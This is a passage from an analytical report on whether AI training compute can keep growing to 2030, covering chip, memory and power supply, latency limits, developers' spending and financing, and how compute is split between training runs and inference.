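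Forecasting chip supply therefore mostly meant forecasting packaging and memory. TSMC planned to expand packaging by 60% a year through 2026, and recent expansions had ranged from 30% to 100%. SK Hynix, the leading producer of HBM, expected demand for it to grow 60% a year, and one analyst firm expected production to grow 45%. Epoch AI assumed that the number of AI chips would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that new chips would be 44% faster than the previous year's. Under these assumptions, the computing capacity produced each year would be 1.9 to 2.9 times that of the year before.

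A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could get about a fifth of the world's chips, that would require about 100 million worldwide. Epoch AI's median forecast was that a single run could use about 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, after subtracting other developers' chips and those serving users. Epoch AI assumed that the largest run could use about 26% of the world's chips, so its forecast implies nearly 400 million worldwide.

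The estimate ranged from 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents for the training run, or 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If TSMC used all its advanced capacity for AI chips until 2030, and packaging and memory kept up, the range would rise to between 1 × 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

### The latency limit

Even with unlimited chips and power, a developer could not finish a training run in an afternoon, because some of the computation has to happen in sequence. Chips can process all the tokens in a batch of text at the same time, but the model's parameters are updated after each batch, and the next batch needs the updated parameters. Within a batch, the model's layers also have to run in order, because each layer uses the previous layer's output. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse.

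Larger batches would reduce the number of steps, but only up to the critical batch size. Each step changes the parameters based on an average over the batch, and more tokens make that average more accurate. Beyond the critical size, the average is already so accurate that more tokens hardly improve the step. Epoch AI assumed batches of 60 million tokens, which is rumoured to be the largest size OpenAI used for GPT-4.

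Each layer needs four matrix multiplications in a row, and the backward pass brings the total to eight. On a server with eight chips, each multiplication takes at least 13.7 microseconds, with 4.5 for the calculation itself and 9.2 for the chips to share the result. A layer therefore takes at least 110 microseconds per batch, however many chips the developer buys.

If each layer takes at least 120 microseconds, the largest model a developer could train in nine months would have about 700 trillion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would need 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens, or 233 million batches. That leaves a tenth of a second for each batch, enough for about 850 layers. Training would take 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

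A cluster of this size would have to spread each multiplication over many servers, and messages travel more slowly between servers than within one. At 400 microseconds per layer, the limit drops to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. But larger models can probably use larger batches. If the critical batch size grows with the cube root of the number of parameters, which is a conjecture, the limit rises about tenfold. Epoch AI settled on a limit of 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² FLOP, at least 15 times the run it considered feasible by 2030. Larger servers or faster links could raise the limit further.

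### How the limits lead to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

| Limit | Available by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 1 × 10²⁸ – 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ – 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips for one run | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10²⁹ – 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Latency | Runs of up to nine months | 3 × 10³⁰ – 1 × 10³² |

A training run has to stay within all of these limits, so the lowest one sets its maximum size. The analysts gave each uncertain input a range of values and simulated many combinations. They let related inputs vary together, since heavy investment in chips will probably come with investment in power. The geometric midpoint of the range for power across several sites is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so the overall result is essentially the power limit. Data had by far the widest range and did not lower the central estimate.

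The result is about what training compute would reach by 2030 if it kept growing fourfold a year, so supply could just about keep up with the trend until then. Epoch AI did not assess whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

Epoch AI's later report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, largely agrees with its 2024 result. It projects that training compute will keep growing four- to fivefold a year and that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much as those of 2025. It finds no single compelling reason for growth to stop before then. The most credible reasons for a slowdown are a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy. The projection is mostly an extrapolation, so it adds less to the 2024 result than evidence about what suppliers have delivered since.

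### Yearly sales and the installed total

Chip sales are the best evidence on whether production is keeping up. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It had grown about sixfold in 2023, in a surge led by Nvidia's new H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is too weak to tell. Any slowdown could also be a pause between chip generations, because Nvidia had only just begun to ship Rubin, its next generation.

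A rate of 2.5 is slightly above the middle of the 1.9 to 2.9 range that the 2024 assumptions imply. Packaging capacity also grew at least as fast as assumed. Epoch AI estimates TSMC's packaging capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. That is growth of about 160% in 2024 and 87% in 2025, compared with an assumed range of 30% to 100%.

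The 2.5-fold rate applies to sales of new chips. The installed total can temporarily grow faster or slower, depending on how large it already is compared with yearly sales. In 2025 the total tripled because sales that year were nearly twice all earlier sales combined. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total's growth will gradually slow to the same rate. The projection below starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 13 million of them in that year, and ignores installation delays and the retirement of old chips.

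| Year | Sold during the year (millions of H100-equivalents) | Total at year end (millions) | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 3.0× |
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 2.7× |
| 2027 | 83 | 137 | 2.6× |
| 2028 | 208 | 345 | 2.5× |
| 2029 | 521 | 866 | 2.5× |

On this path, the world would have by some point in 2027 the 100 million H100-equivalents needed for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If sales grew by 50% a year from 2026, it would still reach that number in 2028. Chip production therefore looks less likely to prevent such a run by 2030 than it did in 2024, although four more years of 2.5-fold growth would require an enormous expansion of factories.

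Published growth rates for the total differ mainly because they cover different chips and periods. Epoch AI found growth of about 2.3-fold a year since 2019 for Nvidia chips alone, and 3.3-fold a year since 2022 for all major designers, but the shorter period is more affected by the surge of 2023. In Romeo Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, the total grows 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. At that rate it would have been about 19 million at the end of 2025. The estimate for that date is 20 million, so the forecast has held up well so far and may prove slightly low.

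*AI in 2030* assumes that the installed total grows 2.3-fold a year, about half the growth it projects for training compute. Training compute can outpace the total for a time because a frontier training run uses only about 2.5% of it while under way, according to Epoch AI. At four- to fivefold growth, that share would reach the 26% assumed in 2024 within three to four years. If runs keep getting 20% longer each year, reaching that share would take roughly four to six years, because longer runs need fewer chips at once. After that, training compute could grow only as fast as the world's chips, plus whatever longer runs added. The trend could therefore last until about 2030, but probably not much longer.

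### How fast the largest sites are growing

Even if the world has enough chips, a developer must be able to connect them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, found that the performance of the largest clusters has doubled every nine months since 2019. Epoch AI's summary of the paper attributes this growth to annual 1.6-fold increases in both the number of chips and the performance per chip.

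The power demand and hardware cost of the largest AI supercomputers doubled every year. If that trend continues, the largest one in 2030 would need 9 GW and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, according to findings quoted by the website Human Progress. The extrapolation depends heavily on how one measures the trend. According to Epoch AI, the power of the largest system rose from 13 MW in January 2019, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, to 280 MW at xAI's Colossus. If Colossus reached that level about six years later, power doubled only about every 16 months, and the same rate would lead to less than 4 GW in 2030. The dataset also covers perhaps only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

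Growth has been faster since then. Between August 2024 and mid-2026, the record for computing capacity at a single site doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If runs also get 20% longer each year, that rate supports about fourfold annual growth in training compute, compared with threefold if the largest site grows 2.5-fold a year. But the new rate is based on ten observations. When Epoch AI randomly varied the estimates to reflect their uncertainty, the rate ranged from 2.3- to 5.1-fold a year.

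The next table shows some of the record-holders. The figures for Colossus 2 and later sites are projections from June 2026. The last column shows the training compute each site could deliver in 90 days at 35% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic.

| Site | Date | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 (xAI) | September 2024 | 100,000 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | June 2025 | 300,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
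| Colossus 2 (xAI) | July 2026 | 1.1 million | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| Goodnight (for Google DeepMind) | October 2027 | 2.0 million | 1.1 × 10²⁸ |
| Hyperion (Meta) | January 2028 | 3.7 million | 2 × 10²⁸ |

Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. The size of the largest site would grow about 2.2-fold a year from Colossus 2 to Hyperion, well below the recent rate. This forecast may be too pessimistic because companies may still expand their sites, but Epoch AI thought delays were more likely than early completions.

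At 35% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in nine months would need about 12 million H100-equivalents, 3.3 times Hyperion's planned capacity. A single site could reach that size at the beginning of 2029 if growth returned to 3.3-fold a year, or around the middle of 2029 at 2.2-fold. The run would then end in late 2029 or early 2030. So a single site could still meet the 2024 forecast, but the developer would have to give the whole site to one model for nine months. Linking several campuses into one cluster would make this easier, but by mid-2026 developers had done it only at smaller scales.

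Power capacity at the largest site has grown more slowly than computing capacity. The record for power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If both trends are right, computing capacity per watt at the largest sites has improved by about 40% a year, faster than the 28% assumed in 2024. The estimates are too rough to confirm this, but if efficiency is improving faster than assumed, less power would be needed in 2030.

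Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle first for November 2026, at about 1,037 MW, and Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW. Colossus 2 still has more computing capacity, so a site's rank by power can differ from its rank by compute. These figures exclude cooling and other overheads, which typically add 20% to 40% to the power used by the computing equipment. The largest site now planned, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028. About 80% of the time, the estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

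The 2024 range of 1 to 5 GW for a single campus therefore looks sound. A campus at the lower end already exists, and Fairwater would be well inside the range two years early. Hyperion should have 1,632 MW for its 3.7 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, the 12 million needed for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 5.4 GW, or 6.5 GW with an overhead of 20%, which is close to the original estimate of 6 GW.

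### Which shortage comes first?

In 2024 Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint and chip manufacturing the second. But it also thought power would be easier to expand than chip manufacturing, because many companies can build power stations and very few can make advanced chips. Events since then support the view that power is easier to expand.

The 2024 forecast left about 30 GW for AI data centres in the United States in 2030. An early count in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* found that the chips sold worldwide, then more than 15 million H100-equivalents, would draw over 10 GW. Epoch AI says a data centre needs about twice as much power as its chips alone, so running all of them would take over 20 GW. It also estimates that about 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States. This suggests that the country already needed about 15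 GW for AI, half the 2030 figure, with four years to go. The calculation is crude, since some chips were still waiting to be installed and the US share is of computing capacity, not power. Even so, the power supply for AI data centres has grown faster than the 2024 forecast predicted.

Memory is the tightest constraint in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) took nearly all of TSMC's packaging output. As TSMC expanded, their share fell to roughly 80–85%. Over the same period, they began to use nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). New chips need much more HBM than older ones. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the earlier H200. The three HBM producers, SK Hynix,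 Samsung and Micron, were effectively sold out by May 2026, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the machines.

Memory is now also the largest part of the cost of making a chip. Epoch AI calculates that memory's share of component spending rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. The four companies' component spending rose by $30 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of that increase.

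A memory shortage is harder for AI companies to overcome than a processor shortage. In 2025 the four designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor production, according to Epoch AI, and phone and computer makers used much of the rest. An AI company that needs more processors can outbid those makers. But AI chips already use almost all the HBM and packaging capacity, so a company that needs more of either has to wait for new factories. Processors may become scarce next, because Rubin and other new chips are moving to the 3-nanometre process and AI will take a larger share of advanced processor capacity.

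Despite these shortages, new computing capacity has so far grown 2.5-fold a year. The shortages raise prices and limit how fast developers can expand. They also make the next two years easier to forecast than the years after, because the factories that will supply chips in 2027 already exist or are under construction.

Construction time limits growth in a similar way. Among the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW ranges from 1 to 3.6 years. The shortest is xAI's plan of 12 months for Colossus 2. A site could therefore open in 2029 even if construction doesn't start until 2027, so the list of planned sites is a poor guide to capacity at the end of the decade. Developers also have to commit money years before they know how well their next models will perform.

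Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once. They would rather increase it perhaps tenfold and see the returns before deciding on the next step. If each step takes longer to prepare, compute grows more slowly even when investors approve every step. With tenfold steps, a lead time of two years allows compute to grow 3.2-fold a year, while a lead time of three years allows only 2.2-fold. The record for a single site shows no such slowdown up to mid-2026, but the sites planned for 2027 and early 2028 would be consistent with one.

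## How much compute can developers afford, and how much goes into one training run?

The largest publicly known training run cost roughly half a billion dollars at rental prices. Anthropic now spends about six times that on compute every month. The leading developers can therefore pay for much larger runs than any they are known to have completed. But they also need compute for experiments and for serving users. Their total compute has been growing faster than the world's supply, and it cannot keep doing so for long.

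### The cost of one run

The simplest way to estimate the cost of a training run is to multiply its chip-hours by an hourly rental price. Denain and Wu assume that an H100-class chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Grok 4 took about 246 million H100-hours, which would cost between $370 million and $740 million at those prices.

Buying a cluster costs far more than renting it for one training run. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, estimates in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) that a system of 100,000 H100s costs $4 billion to $5 billion, including buildings and networking. Renting the same chips for 90 days would cost $320 million to $650 million. The owner can use the cluster for years, so only part of the purchase price should count toward one run. Published costs for the same model can differ tenfold if one analyst counts the whole cluster and another counts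 only the run.

Ben Cottier and colleagues made the best-known historical estimate of training costs in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). They spread the price of the hardware over its useful life, added electricity, and found that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. On this measure, GPT-4 cost about $40 million, and they expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. At the same growth rate from GPT-4, the cost would have reached about $310 million by July 2025, somewhat less than Grok 4's. Starting from Grok 4 instead, it would have passed $1 billion in the spring of 2026, but no developer has published figures that would confirm this.

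A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030, would take about 80 billion H100-hours at 35% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic. At the same rental prices, that would cost $120 billion to $240 billion. If a dollar buys 30% more computation each year, the cost falls to $42 billion to $84 billion after four years. The cluster would again cost more than the run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, so the 5.4 to 6.5 GW needed for this run would cost over $200 billion at 2026 prices.

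### Who pays for the hardware

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, so most of the money comes first from four large technology companies. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks what the four expect to spend in 2026:

| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
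| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft had lowered its planned spending by $5 billion since July because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, not because it wanted less. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which uses a slightly different measure, projects $770 billion for the year and over $1 trillion in 2027 if the trend continues. These figures include spending on warehouses and ordinary computing, so they overstate the spending on AI.

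The companies can no longer cover such sums from their own business. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report, puts the combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon (the cash left after running costs and investment) at $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and minus $45.2 billion a year later. The market value of the largest technology companies fell by nearly $900 billion after the quarterly results. Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to raise $85 billion by selling securities, and Meta $95 billion. Further growth in capex therefore depends more on outside investors than it did a year ago.

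### How fast developers' spending is growing

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The annual figures below for 2024 and 2025 come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI's 2026 figure is a spending commitment that Epoch AI reports. Anthropic's 2026 figure covers the first half of the year and comes from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

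| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $6.8 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 2026 | about $50 billion (commitment) | nearly $19 billion in nine months |

If Anthropic spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, it will spend about $29 billion in 2026, 4.2 times as much as in 2025.

Spending and compute can grow at different rates. If a dollar buys 30% more computation each year, threefold growth in spending gives nearly fourfold growth in compute. In May 2026, however, Epoch AI reported that the price of renting an AI chip for an hour had risen about 30% that year. Anthropic usually reserves capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand exceeded what it had reserved. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, the company made up the shortfall with $5 billion of short-term capacity, at much higher prices than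 in its long contracts. Its compute has probably grown less in 2026 than its spending on compute.

Anthropic has contracts committing it to spend about $895 billion, nearly all on compute. About $70 billion of that total falls due within 12 months. Compared with the third quarter's annual rate of $40 billion, $70 billion over the following year implies growth of about 2.4-fold a year. This is closer to a minimum than a forecast, since Anthropic can still buy additional short-term capacity.

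### Why the leading developers cannot keep outgrowing the world

Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in May 2026 that the leading developers have found it easy to grow partly because they started with a small share of the world's chips.

He starts with how much compute the leading developers use. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents, or 20% to 30% of what was operating worldwide. The AI laboratories inside Google and Meta used perhaps another 15%, so all five probably used less than half. You calls all of these estimates tentative. Those for Google and Meta are the least certain, because neither company reveals how much of its hardware goes to its laboratory. But even if Google's and Meta's laboratories used every chip their parent companies owned, which is about a third of the world total, a good part of the world's compute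 would still belong to others.

OpenAI's computing power has also grown faster than the world's installed compute, which tripled in 2025. OpenAI's data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. With more efficient chips, its computing power grew about fourfold a year, and Anthropic's probably grew faster still. By You's own admission, this is too little history to establish a stable trend. OpenAI's forecast for 2027, a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, already implies slower growth. Reaching 12 GW by the end of that year would take 2.5-fold annual growth in power, compared with roughly threefold in 2024 and 2025.

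The last premise is that no one can use more than all the chips there are. In You's example, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and grow fourfold a year while the total triples. Their share after t years is

20% × (4/3)^t.

It doubles when (4/3)^t = 2, which takes ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4 years, and reaches 80% after 4.8 years. The world total may grow more slowly than this, since Epoch AI found in October that the computing power of newly sold chips was growing 2.5-fold a year. The share then rises much faster:

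| Years | Share if the world total grows 3× a year | Share if it grows 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | impossible (over 100%) |
| 5 | 84% | impossible |

The two developers' growth has to slow towards that of world supply well before their share reaches 100%. It is harder to say how soon, because most of the remaining compute belongs to companies that want to keep it or have promised it to others for years. A developer can still pay some of these companies to give up their compute. Anthropic now rents all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year under the terms reported in May. By the time of Anthropic's stock-market filing in October, its agreement with xAI, now called SpaceXAI, was worth up to $120.5 billion.

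### What fourfold growth would then cost

Once the leading developers have most of the world's chips, they can only keep growing fourfold a year if the world's compute also grows fourfold. Over time that requires chip sales to quadruple every year. If a dollar buys 30% more computation each year, capex has to grow by

4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1 times a year.

In You's own, more cautious words, capex would have to "more than" double. That also fits a more favourable reading of recent data. In 2025 newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold while large cloud companies' capex rose by about 70%, so each dollar seems to have bought nearly 60% more compute than the year before. At that rate capex would need to grow 2.5-fold. Part of the apparent gain may only reflect a shift of capex from other things to AI, which can't continue indefinitely.

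Suppose AI capex is $1 trillion in 2027, the starting point that You uses. That is already almost 1% of world output, and at 3.1-fold annual growth, capex would reach about $3 trillion in 2028 and $9.5 trillion in 2029. The first year of faster growth would also be harder than the later ones. If the world's compute has been growing 2.5-fold a year, quadrupling it in the next year requires sales of compute to jump fivefold and capex almost fourfold.

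You concludes that this could happen only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically. Otherwise, growth at the leading developers would slow but not stop, because constant spending on chips would still add to the stock for years and each new chip would be better than the last.

### Nesov's case for a slowdown after 2028

Nesov reaches a similar conclusion from the cost of a single training system. GPT-4's system had about 24,000 A100 chips in 2022. The largest planned for 2026, at Abilene in Texas, was to have 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Between the two, computing power grows about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Price-performance improves only about 1.4-fold a year, so more money has to make up the rest:

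| Year | Cost of the largest training system |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | $140 billion |
| 2030 | $770 billion |

Nesov considers the 2028 figure borderline plausible and the 2030 figure out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Once spending stops rising, the largest system can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, 1.4-fold a year. From 2022 to 2028 computing power would have grown about 2,000-fold. At the slower rate, another 2,000-fold increase takes until about 2050. (He also expects natural text to run out around 2029, about when spending can no longer keep up the pace.)

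Several readers replied that 1.4-fold a year is too low. Chip designers now earn very large profits, and if demand stopped growing they would have to cut prices, making data centres with Nvidia chips perhaps 30% to 60% cheaper. Nesov answered that prices could fall this way only once. At 1.4-fold a year, the second 2,000-fold increase would take more than 22 years, and even a 60% saving would shorten that by less than three. Another reader thought that chip output would keep growing about 30% a year and chip performance 20%, for a combined 1.56-fold, which would cut the time to about 17 years. These objections would change the estimated length of the slow period much more than its start date.

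That date depends on revenue, which has grown much faster since Nesov wrote in 2025 than it had before. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion a year later and $105 billion in August 2026. Anthropic's part of the total is slightly inflated relative to OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies and OpenAI counts only its own share. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone took in $17 billion that quarter.

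A $140 billion system would cost $28 billion a year before interest and electricity if spread over five years, the length of Anthropic's lease on some of its Google chips. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year. In the first half of 2026 it kept about 66 cents of each dollar after paying for serving, cloud partners and marketing. If that proportion held, it would have about $45 billion a year for research, training and everything else. On this rough comparison, the $140 billion system, which Nesov thought borderline for 2028, looks affordable, though it would take most of that money. A $770 billion system would cost $154 billion a year over the same period, about 1.5 times the combined annual revenue rate of both companies in August.

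Developers also don't need the cash in advance. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how nearly $50 billion of debt financed an expansion that Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Of this, investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys more than 1 GW of Google chips and leases them to Anthropic, with the chips as collateral. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of the $30 billion carries 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such promise, ranks behind the rest for repayment and carries 8.5%. A further $15.2 billion went into data centres, with similar support from Google. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to hold back compute in the near term.

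This arrangement mostly shifts the risk rather than removing it. The lenders agreed partly because Broadcom and Google backed the loans, and neither company can guarantee unlimited amounts. Anthropic's commitments are nearly seven times its cash. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, Anthropic's annual revenue has to reach the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup them.

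The latest quarter's results don't settle whether revenue will keep growing quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew 47%, down from 144% in the quarter before, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. But 47% a quarter is more than fourfold a year, and it was short of compute, which may have kept sales below demand. You and Bye think the surge may have come from coding agents becoming good enough to be widely useful. If so, growth could soon settle down unless AI passes another such threshold. They calculate that if the industry's revenue tripled every year, it would equal the world economy in about six years, so growth has to slow before then or radically change the economy.

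Developers' money seems likely to last beyond 2028, but perhaps not for long. In Nesov's figures, the cost of the largest system grows 2.35-fold a year, so a developer with ten times as much to spend could keep up with that growth for only another 2.7 years.

### Inference, experiments and the final run

Developers use compute for final training runs and serving users, but also for smaller experiments, generating training data, failed runs and models they never release. Denain and Wu were able to measure how two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, divided their compute because both had disclosed their research spending to sell shares in Hong Kong.

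They compared each company's reported spending on research compute over one year with the cost of training the models it released in the year starting one quarter later, since the spending comes before the release. They estimated the training cost from each model's FLOP and the chips' utilisation and rental price, and repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

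| Developer | Research compute spending in a year | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

Companies other than OpenAI, including some behind the frontier, therefore also had low shares. A developer that is catching up should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from others what works. MiniMax fits this idea but Z.ai doesn't, and MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, which is an underestimate because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo.

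These are shares of spending. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

The split between research and serving users also varies. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference, a ratio of about 60 to 40. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026, at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving paying customers and at most another 7% to free access. The remaining two-thirds covered training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, which would include office work by staff. Some of these figures are the outlet's estimates.

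If Anthropic also gives a tenth of its research compute to final runs, it spends about $2.6 billion a year on them at the third-quarter rate. At $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, this buys around 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times the estimate for Grok 4. But Anthropic has to divide that compute among all the models it releases in a year, and the one-tenth share is based on another company's spending in a different year.

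### How a changing share affects the largest run

The compute used in a developer's largest training run is the developer's total compute multiplied by the run's share of it, so the run's growth depends on changes in both. If total compute grows fourfold a year and the share stays the same, the largest run also grows fourfold a year. With the same growth in total compute, the run grows 5.7-fold a year if its share doubles over two years, and 2.8-fold a year if its share halves over two years.

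OpenAI's recent history shows that the compute for final training runs can grow more slowly than a developer's total compute. In 2024, about $500 million of the $6.8 billion OpenAI spent on compute, or 7%, went to final runs. By 2025, roughly half of its compute was serving users. If final runs still took a tenth of the other half, their share of the total had dropped to about 5%, and the compute going into them grew about 2.7-fold while OpenAI's total grew fourfold. GPT-5 is a more extreme case, because it very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5 even though OpenAI had more compute than ever in the year it came out.

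A developer that uses a low share of its compute for its largest run can also raise that share when growth in its total compute slows. Suppose that growth slows to 2.5-fold a year, in line with world supply. By raising the share from 5% to 25%, the developer could keep its largest run growing fourfold a year for another 3.4 years. After that, the run could grow no faster than the total unless the developer took still more compute from experiments and customers. Record training runs could thus stay on trend for a few years after the slowdown that You describes, though with less research for each run. A developer may also leave available compute unused for other reasons, as happened during the safety pauses of 2026.

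The main pressure in the other direction comes from users. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity, could generate if they ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. The estimate is based on the time the chips need for arithmetic and for moving data from memory, adjusted to match 111 real measurements. The chips that existed at the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000 tokens, as in long coding sessions.

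The analysts estimate that demand could be 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second, so there was enough capacity for short requests but perhaps already too little for long ones. Inference capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year. The number of tokens Google processes has been growing roughly tenfold a year, as has an outside estimate of the total for all providers. If both rates continue, the ratio of demand to supply will grow 2.9-fold a year, and even a fivefold surplus will disappear in about 18 months.

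The comparison between the two growth rates is weaker than it looks. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the new tokens come from small models, which need far less compute per token than Kimi K2.6. Falling prices have also encouraged use, so demand would have grown more slowly at constant prices. If the shortage becomes severe, developers can raise the price of their largest models and move other users to smaller ones.

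Anthropic has limited use at busy hours, and its filing says demand consistently exceeds its available compute. It still put about two-thirds of its compute spending into research, training and internal use in the first half of 2026, turning some customers away or making them wait so that it could keep developing models. This choice forgoes more revenue as each unit of compute earns more from customers. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. If a developer responded by cutting research from two-thirds of its compute to one-third over two years, and final runs kept the same share of research compute, fourfold growth a year in its total compute would give its final runs only 2.8-fold growth a year.

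## How much data does a given amount of compute call for?

To get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute, a developer needs roughly 20 tokens of text per model parameter. Under this rule, the best model size and the best amount of text both grow with the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute calls for ten times the text. But the rule comes from experiments millions of times smaller than the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP training run that may be feasible by 2030. How well it works for forecasting depends on whether the ratio stays the same as compute grows.

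### From larger models to more text

The first widely used answer, from Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, was to put most additional compute into model size. They found that the best model size grows in proportion to C^0.73, where C is compute, and the best amount of text in proportion to C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on about 1.8 times as much text. They reasoned that larger models learn more from each token, so the most efficient use of compute is to train a very large model and stop long before it has finished improving.

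Developers followed this advice for about two years. Gopher was much larger than GPT-3 but was trained on no more text. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters but was trained on only 270 billion tokens, or about half a token per parameter.

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that these models were far too large for their compute. They estimated the best balance in three ways:

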